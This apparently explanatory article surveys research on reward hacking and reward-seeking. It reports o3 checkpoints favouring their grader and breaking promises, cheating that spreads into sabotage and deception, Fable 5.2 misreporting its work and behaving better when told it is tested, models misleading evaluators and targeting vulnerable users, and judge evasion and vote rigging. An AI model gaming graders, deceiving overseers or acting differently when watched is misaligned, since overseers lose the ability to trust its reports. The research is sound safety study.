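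In autumn 2026, OpenAI submitted a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Five outside experts reviewed it. Douglas and colleagues explained during the review that the experts were concentrating on whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

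Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that this review was needed. A computer could determine whether the proof was valid, but the theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Such a theorem establishes that something meeting certain conditions exists, and if the conditions are too loose, a different theory may also meet them. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, and the kernel does not check attribution.

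## Do trained systems come to aim at the grader itself?

A precise specification and a well-protected grader leave a policy fewer ways to earn an undeserved score, but they don't determine what it learns from training. The policy may learn to do the work, or it may learn tricks that work on a particular grader. It may also learn reward-seeking, the general habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying that. Replacing human evaluators with an automated grader can make an old trick useless, but a reward-seeking policy will adapt to the new grader.

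### A trick or an aim

Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right instead, which earned the same score because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

A coding policy can be just as ambiguous. The table shows how three policies would handle the login bug from the first section. The policy with a learned trick writes code that handles only the inputs it finds in the tests.

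| Situation | Honest policy | Policy with a learned trick | Reward-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are thorough | Repairs the login | Tries the trick and fails | Repairs the login |
| The tests are loose | Repairs the login | Passes with the trick | Passes by the easiest means |
| A reviewer's opinion replaces the tests | Repairs the login | Still uses the trick | Writes what the reviewer will like |

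Reward-seeking can be identified only when the policy's information about the grader changes. Otherwise, it looks like honesty if the tests are thorough and can look like a trick if they are loose.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is aiming at the grader. Højmark and colleagues studied *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts. In one example, which the researchers chose for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model deliberately ignored the user's request and gave an even number.

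A model can also act on such information without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had been helping the model earn reward.

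### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To measure reward-seeking without relying on what a model writes, Højmark and colleagues change what it believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour follows. They start with something harmless, such as whether a program builds a list with an ordinary loop or with a *comprehension*, a more compact form:

1. The researchers describe two imaginary worlds. In one, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
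2. A language model expands each description into about 9,200 documents, including blog posts, memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

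A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually convert each rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.4, while a rise from 50% to 59% counts as 0.4.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve it or take it for a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between the grader's preference and the users' as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. The documents avoid this problem because the model learns their content during training. They describe only what the grader rewards, not how models respond, so the model can't copy its behaviour from them.

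The documents give users the opposite preference because an earlier version of the method, which described only one preference, failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and started using them. A model that learns only the grader's preference could also infer that users share it, and researchers then couldn't tell from a change in its code whom it was trying to please.

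Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and note that the original model already favoured the grader. If they are right, the method is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whom a single version is trying to please.

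### The promise that o3 kept or broke

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from a training run that was designed to improve capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to anything they read. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on a task involving a promise, but weaker and less consistent on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

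A preference for one coding style over another does no harm, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per figure:

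| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had learned anything from the documents, so the 87% is not evidence that they made it dishonest. The large change was in the other copy, which nearly always kept its word after learning that the grader rewards honesty. That copy would score highly on an ordinary honesty test, but its honesty apparently depended on what it expected the grader to reward. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

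These figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the checkpoints had no safety training. The tests also cover only tasks that involve at least some code, and a model may be more attentive to its grader there than in conversation. In some tests, the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them, which could hide reward-seeking. The researchers matched the two sides' documents for length and tone, but some other difference could still have made the grader's preferences more persuasive.

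*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with programmatic graders, and did not reproduce the result. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. The training may have been too short to produce reward-seeking, or the model may not have learned what the documents said. But it is a reason not to assume that every model trained against programmatic graders becomes a reward-seeker.

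### What training to cheat teaches

A policy that cheats has not necessarily become a reward-seeker. It could have learned one narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests so that they don't run. To find out whether cheating goes with a broader interest in the grader, Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. They used the choice between comprehensions and loops, and averaged the gaps between the grader and the other three authorities:

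| Model | Gap before training to reward hack | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Using a comprehension isn't cheating, and a policy that had learned only to skip tests shouldn't shift towards the grader's preferred form. The change in gpt-oss-120b is therefore good evidence that it learned something more general. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which suggests that the extent of generalisation depends heavily on the model, though it is hard to say why from only two models.

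### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Learning to cheat can also affect behaviour that has little to do with scores. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using programming environments from Claude Sonnet 3.7's training. They first taught a model about ways to cheat, so that it would find them, then trained it by reinforcement learning. During this training, they gave it six tests for other misconduct, such as sabotaging research code or framing a colleague.

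Misconduct rose on all six tests at about the point when the model began cheating successfully in more than 2% of its attempts. It did not rise in a comparison run that penalized cheating. The documents that taught the model about cheating did not increase misconduct by themselves, and misconduct spread in the same way when the researchers described the tricks in the prompt instead. The misconduct therefore seems to come from cheating and being rewarded for it, rather than from reading about it.

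One explanation for why misconduct spreads is that rewarding cheating, which the developers don't want, also strengthens whatever in the network makes the model disregard them. *Inoculation prompting* tries to break this link by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that environment. The model still learns to cheat there, but it is following its instructions, and the misconduct spreads much less. Anthropic lists this method as one of three remedies that worked, along with preventing the cheating and making the training more diverse.

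The same idea might make reward-seeking less likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that inoculation prompting can bring a well-meaning policy closer to the highest possible score. An obedient policy scores lower than a reward-seeking one when the instructions forbid a trick that the grader rewards. If the instructions permit the trick, both policies can use it, so training is less likely to favour the reward-seeking one. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation prompting only a partial remedy, because it can still have undesirable effects outside training.

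Reading that cheating is acceptable doesn't seem to be enough to stop the effects of learning to cheat from spreading. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to inoculate a model with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The effects still spread when the researchers trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, adapted from Zhong and colleagues' ImpossibleBench.

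This result raises a question about the o3 experiments, which also used documents to change a model's beliefs. Those beliefs clearly influenced o3, since the two copies behaved so differently. But a belief that guides a model's choices may still be too shallow to change what the model learns from a reward. An instruction present every time the model cheats may affect that learning more than background knowledge does.

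Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026 and found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### Why varied training may favour the habit

Reinforcement learning rewards outputs, but it can also spread any trait that tends to accompany high-scoring outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the *Price equation*, which biologists use to study natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an output shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that output's probability. If each output's s stays fixed, then

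change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if training favours outputs that show the trait. Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs contain reasoning about the grader, and one training step multiplies the probability of those outputs by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.95. The average of ω × s is 0.24, and the average of ω times the average of s is 0.20. The covariance is the difference, 0.04, so the share rises from 20% to 24%. The calculation is the same whether or not the designers wanted such reasoning, and whether or not the grader could see it.

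If outputs that show the trait score no better or worse than others, the covariance is zero and this kind of selection doesn't affect the trait. A sound grader that gives honest and reward-seeking policies the same score will therefore neither encourage reward-seeking nor remove it.

Van der Weij and colleagues develop a similar framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model of the process, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A general habit can earn reward in more environments than a trick can. Suppose a training run has 10,000 steps, divided equally among ten kinds of task, each with its own trick. Training can reinforce each trick in only 1,000 steps, or in only 100 if there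 are a hundred kinds of task. But in both cases, a habit of working out what the grader rewards could be useful in all 10,000 steps.

That calculation assumes, as a comment on *Physics of RL* also notes, that what a policy learns about graders in one kind of task carries over to the rest. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The comment adds that reasoning about reward might also help a policy discover good strategies faster, even if it doesn't help at first.

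The standard way to get rid of a trick is to vary the training until the trick stops working. For the agent that ran to the right, that would have meant moving the coin. If the hypothesis is right, more variety could replace many narrow tricks with one general habit that is harder to detect.

### Visible cheating has become rare in some models

Despite these concerns, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seldom cheat openly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA:

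| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Chance could easily explain a difference as small as the one between the two GPT models, but not the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but these aren't successive versions of one model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

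Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers not only tampering with a scorer but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using. A low rate of cheating is therefore good for people who use these agents, whatever the reason for it.

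Training probably explains much of the difference. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, from The Decoder, reports that the UK AI Security Institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable it is. But training that punishes cheating could either make the policy less inclined to cheat or teach a reward-seeking policy that graders now penalize cheating. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises the second possibility and warns that the lesson might not carry over to situations with no clear grader. Gray Swan's rates can't be used to distinguish the two, because both policies would do the task without cheating.

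Models' own accounts don't settle whether they aim at the grader. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some seem to have misunderstood what the rules allowed, so they may have denied cheating without lying.

### Telling Claude Fable 5.2 about the test

A small experiment in November 2026 came closer to testing why a model avoids cheating. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a *honeypot*, a task that deliberately offers an easy way to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The table shows how often two versions of Claude took the shortcut:

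| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 also cheated less than other models across the benchmark that peralice was developing. Its average was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In some of the runs that the grader marked as cheating, peralice found that Fable's description of its work didn't match its code. Fable had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its programs, and the difference mattered. These runs had at first looked like the grader's mistakes because the descriptions sounded honest. Fable 5.2 also exploited the flaws in a Terminal-Bench task whose target had been raised to make it hard to reach honestly.

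Fable 5.2 may behave well only when it picks up signs that it is being watched. Højmark and colleagues would call that reward-seeking, since they count an evaluator or a monitor as a grader. But the extra line may also have worked as an instruction. A model that aims to do what its users intend could reasonably take a mention of "agent behaviour" as a sign that they care how it completes the task, and avoid the shortcut for that reason. Fable 5.1 might have had the same aims, whatever they were, and not recognised that the line was relevant.

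The experiment used one line and one honeypot, and peralice calls the result very tentative. One sentence removed most of Fable 5.2's cheating on this task, so the cheating was not fixed. The experiment can't show that the model's 4.1% in Gray Swan's tracker was pretence without evidence that Fable recognised those scenarios as tests and would otherwise have cheated more. Fable 5.1's results also suggest that a model can cheat almost as much after being told about a test, so a low rate in a test isn't necessarily pretence.

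Anthropic looked for such awareness in a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, by examining its internal activity during a behavioural audit and having another model judge the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the model's sense that it was being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

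Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish between the explanations for Fable's behaviour. One copy of Fable 5.2 would learn that benchmarks of agent behaviour reward finishing a task by any means while its developers want honesty, and another would learn the reverse. If the extra line reduced cheating equally in both copies, Fable would probably be treating it as a request for honest work. If it reduced cheating only in the copy that learned that benchmarks reward honesty, Fable would be trying to satisfy the grader.

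## When is a machine easier to secure than a person, and when harder?

Training can push a policy towards exploiting its grader's weaknesses, whether or not the policy is trying to manipulate the grader. Replacing people with machines therefore improves security only if the machines' weaknesses are harder to exploit. That depends partly on how often each grader makes mistakes and how many times someone can try to exploit them.

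### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge whether the outputs were correct. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code.

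During training, reward models scored the answers, and a program scored the code by running the two easiest tests for each problem. The human evaluators took no part in this scoring. The researchers chose the crude code grader because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. It agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). If the evaluators made more mistakes after training, then something the policy had learned from an automated grader also misled people.

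| Task and training grader | False-accept rate before | After | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

After training, the models had barely improved at either task, but the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. In the first setting, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong, which is worse than chance. They don't seem to have been careless, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. On the questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and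 contradicted itself less. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with an accurate grader misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the original study's training. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models were never given the stories. A policy trained this way can learn to give answers that sound right, but not to work out which answers are correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

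Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with general preferences, using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little but still showed no reward hacking, so the missing text alone can't explain the earlier hacking. They did not repeat the human study.

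The training was flawed, but the evaluators had the stories and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can fool people who have three minutes to check a text of about 5,000 tokens, though much weaker evidence that ordinary training teaches models to do so.

### When the graders are users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, users described a harmful habit to the model, which acted as a therapist. Only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging the habit. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them in the conversation, and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate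 advice.

Behaviour like this is hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, did not distinguish this model from the original.

Williams and colleagues then used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In another, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but when the judge was added, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what training does if some users reward such behaviour, not how many real users would.

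A paid rater is harder to target than a user in a long conversation, who reveals much more. Williams and colleagues point out that the policy normally has no information about the particular rater who will read its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

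Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users liked the update. It later called that decision wrong. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

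Users' approval was misleading in this case, but the only warning before the launch also came from people, the testers who noticed a change nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI has since said it will let such impressions block a launch even when the measurements look good.

### Rigged votes on leaderboards

A manipulator who can become a human grader doesn't have to persuade one. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A program then ranks the models from the votes using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use.

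*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simulated attacks based on 1.7 million real votes. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because a simple program could usually recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 dishonest votes. Casting those votes would have required about 206,000 prompts, because the chosen model seldom came up.

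Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method. The ranking formula links all the models' scores, so a vote between two other models can also change the score of the model being promoted. By rigging those votes too, they needed only hundreds to raise models' ranks.

Defences can't rule out such attacks, but they can make them expensive. The 2025 study of simulated attacks gives the manipulator's cost as

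cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of recognising the model

Without any defences, nearly all of this cost is the last item, which the researchers estimate at $440. If the leaderboard counted each prompt only once, the manipulator would have to prepare a new one every time. At about $2.20 each, 206,000 prompts would cost roughly $453,000, though Min and colleagues' method would need fewer. Limits on votes per account raise the cost of the first item. When the study came out, Chatbot Arena already had some defences, and its operators knew of no attempts to rig the ranking.

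The leaderboard's operators can also look for voters with unusual preferences, but a manipulator can hide by following the published ranking in votes that don't matter to the manipulation. The researchers suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out. More inaccuracy makes manipulators easier to catch but also makes the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

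The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Rigged votes equal to at most 10% of the total raised a model by up to 20 places. Adding copies of carefully chosen rivals raised a model by up to 15 places, and combining all the methods raised one by up to 45.

A manipulator can raise a model's ranking without casting a dishonest vote, by writing prompts only in a language that the model handles unusually well and then voting for whichever answer is better. The program adds up the votes correctly, but the ranking gives that language too much weight. More careful voters would not solve this problem, because it lies in the choice of prompts and the rule for combining the votes.

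### People and machines on the same responses

Studies of attacks on AI safety training usually report how often the attacked model gave a harmful response, and they usually rely on an automated judge to identify those responses. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Yang Gao (2026) tested four such judges on 596 responses, each labelled by three people, and treated the majority label as correct. A false accept here is a harmful response that the judge labels harmless.

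Gao then added harmless text, such as a polite introduction, around the harmful responses that each judge had caught. The last column shows how often at least one of four such additions changed the judge's verdict.

| Judge | False-accept rate | Caught responses that it passed after an addition |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained for this task | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 35.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6% | 83.0% |
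| Qwen2.5 3B | 94.1% | 100% |

The bottom row rests on only 16 responses, because the smallest judge caught so few. All three general models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Gao tested no leading model. The table is best read as a warning against choosing a judge without checking it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), as Gao summarises it, found that judges agree less with people when the attack, the attacked model or the data changes, which is a reason to repeat the check.

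The specialised classifier did far better, but its internal numbers are public. An attacker can therefore practise on a downloaded copy and calculate which added characters will change its verdict, which isn't possible with a human grader. Gao added characters chosen this way to 30 harmful responses that the classifier had confidently caught, and it then passed 21 of them.

Two annotators also checked 80 of the responses that had fooled a judge. They disagreed about five, and Gao concluded that all five were harmful. In two of these cases, an opening refusal had misled one of the annotators, as it had misled the machines. The trick works on people too, but apparently much less often. The comparison favours people, because Gao chose only responses that had already fooled a machine and the annotators had practised beforehand.

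### What a judge knows about the consequences

People may grade differently when they know how a bad mark will affect someone. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges do the same. They had three judges label the same responses as safe or unsafe, and varied only a short notice in the judge's instructions about what would happen to the model that wrote the responses. The notice usually had the largest effect on borderline responses. The table shows the share that each judge labelled unsafe out of 150 borderline responses to requests from a standard collection called HarmBench.

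| Notice to the judge | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 33.1% | 38.7% |
| Low scores lead to retraining | 32.7% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| Low scores lead to permanent shutdown | 33.3% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| High scores lead to release to millions of users | 34.7% | 23.3% | 31.3% |

Every notice made every judge more lenient. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so a developer reading it would probably have missed the effect.

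It is less clear that the judges were sparing the other model. If they were, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect. But it affected DeepSeek-R1 much less than the threat of retraining did, and the two threats had about the same effect on the other two judges. The prospect of releasing an unsafe model to millions of people should have made the judges stricter. The experiment also didn't include a notice of similar length that mentioned no consequences, so any "important context" might have changed the verdicts.

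The effect was smaller on a second collection of responses, and sometimes reversed. Qwen labelled 41.3% of that collection's borderline responses unsafe without a notice and 43.3% when told about a shutdown. Gupta and colleagues report that the retraining notice lowered Qwen's rate by an average of 2.5 points across both collections, but in their detailed results the drop is 2.5 points for HarmBench alone and 1.3 for both together.

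Developers can remove this pressure from a machine by leaving the notice out, while it is much harder to keep an employee from knowing that a low score will delay a launch. But a machine can also give in to arguments. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that LLM judges gave stable verdicts when asked again, but often reversed them when challenged in conversation. Neither the judges' confidence nor their revised explanations showed which verdicts were vulnerable. A judge should therefore not take replies from whoever submitted the work it is grading.

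### The two kinds of grader compared

The table separates LLM judges from programs because these two kinds of machine grader have very different weaknesses. The prices per comparison are the 2023 estimates from the first section.

| Property | Person | LLM judge | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed | Usually few, since people tire | As many as the owner permits | As many as the owner permits |
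| Cost per attempt | About $0.67 for a comparison | About $0.06 for a comparison | The computing time for a run |
| Secrecy | High for an unknown rater, low for a user in conversation | Low if the submitter can run the same model | Low for published code, higher for hidden answers |
| Repeatability | Varies with the person, the day and the time available | Fairly high, but sensitive to wording | Usually exact |
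| Repair after a failure | Slow, since each person has to learn | Fast once someone finds the cause | Fast once someone finds the cause |
| Shared errors across copies | Partial | Complete for copies of one model | Complete |
| Outside pressure | Money, employers, sympathy | Statements about consequences, arguments | None, though its owner may face some |
| Ability to notice something odd | Good, even without instructions | Uneven | None beyond its written checks |

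Several of the machine's advantages also help an attacker. A developer can try thousands of submissions on a machine before relying on it, but anyone else with a copy can do the same to look for weaknesses. Because changes reach every copy at once, a new fault can spread as widely as a repair.

Repair is fast only after someone notices the problem. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because users' reactions had made the fault obvious. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers spread for months before anyone traced them to a reward, although the reward was easy to remove.

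People's errors are also correlated. In every setting of Wen and colleagues' study, at least 71% of the evaluators got worse, so replacing one evaluator with another would often not have helped. But some evaluators did not get worse, and a group of people will usually include someone who reacts differently, while a thousand copies of a program will all react the same way.

### A hundred attempts at the machine

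Suppose a person passes 20% of bad submissions and a machine passes 2%. If 100 people each send in one bad submission, the machine is the better choice, because it passes about two of them while the person passes about 20.

Now suppose that one determined submitter can try the machine 100 times, and needs to succeed only once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undeserved pass is

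1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

| Attempts at the machine | Chance of at least one undeserved pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 11 | 19.9% |
| 12 | 21.5% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

A person who looks at one submission and can't be asked again is safer than a machine that allows 12 attempts. More generally, let p be the person's false-accept rate and q the machine's, and let the submitter have k attempts at the person and n at the machine. The machine is safer if

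(1 − q)^n > (1 − p)^k

which is the same as

n / k < log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With these rates, the right-hand side is about 11, so the machine is safer as long as it allows no more than about 11 attempts for each attempt at the person. A person who allowed 100 attempts would almost certainly pass something bad, so any advantage the person has comes from allowing fewer attempts.

The machine's owner could impose the same limit. Otherwise, the machine has to be much more accurate, with a false-accept rate of about 0.22%, to keep the risk over 100 attempts down to the person's 20%.

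The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can make it overestimate or underestimate the risk. If a grading program always gives the same work the same result, submitting that work 100 times is no more likely to fool it than submitting it once. But a submitter who sees the score can learn from each failure, as the program that edited answers to suit an LLM judge did, and may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Hiding or delaying the score makes this learning harder.

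The price of grading doesn't necessarily discourage an attacker either. Getting one bad submission past the machine takes 50 attempts on average, and getting one past the person takes five. At the prices in the table, grading those attempts costs $3.00 with the machine and $3.35 with the person, because the machine's lower price roughly offsets its much lower error rate. In training, the developer pays for all of these attempts and can afford many more with a cheaper grader.

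### When each is the safer choice

The number of attempts matters most when a single undeserved pass would be a disaster, for example by allowing the release of a dangerous system. A careful person who sees one final submission may then be safer than a machine the submitter could practise on. The person needs enough time, and should be unknown to the submitter and free of pressure to give a particular answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had too little time, and ChatGPT's conversations with the users who rated it gave it information about them.

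When each mistake does only a little harm, the total number of mistakes matters more. A machine with a low false-accept rate is then usually better, provided that nobody finds a trick that always works. Suppose someone finds a trick that gets past every copy of the machine, and another that gets past 20% of people. With 1,000 bad submissions a day, the machine passes 1,000 and the people pass 200. If it takes D_m days to repair the machine and D_p days to teach the people, the machine does less harm in total only if

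D_m < 0.2 × D_p

The machine's owner has to find and fix the fault at least five times as fast. This is realistic if someone regularly reviews a sample of the machine's scores, but not if those scores are the only sign that something is wrong.

The case for a machine is strongest when the task has a definite test and the submitter can't access the grader. An isolated test harness or a proof checker can have a false-accept rate close to zero, in which case even a very large number of attempts may be acceptable. But that rate covers only what the test measures. For the login bug, a program can safely check thousands of repairs against a blank password, but a security engineer is more likely to notice that one of them has disabled password logins altogether.

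Developers can also require a submission to pass both graders. If their errors are independent and the submitter has one attempt, a bad submission gets through 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% of the time. The protection shrinks quickly if the submitter can practise on the machine. If the submitter has 100 attempts at the machine and one successful submission goes on to the person, the chance is 0.87 × 0.2, or about 17%, which is hardly better than the 20% for the person alone. If every submission that passes the machine goes on to the person, the chance rises to 33%.

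Even these figures hold only if a submission that fools the machine is no more likely than others to fool the person. The programming experiment in Wen and colleagues' study suggests that it is more likely, since a model that had learned to pass two easy tests also became better at getting faulty code past the students.

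## Can the incentive to manipulate be removed instead of the grader hardened?

Isolating a grader, limiting attempts at it or adding a second one all make manipulation less likely to succeed, but a policy that does succeed still gets the higher score. Some training methods try to ensure that even successful manipulation brings no reward. The counterfactual Oracle gets no reward for manipulating the people who read its forecasts, because their reactions never affect its score. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, changes only what the policy learns from cheating, which still raises the score.

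### Feedback on a separately chosen action

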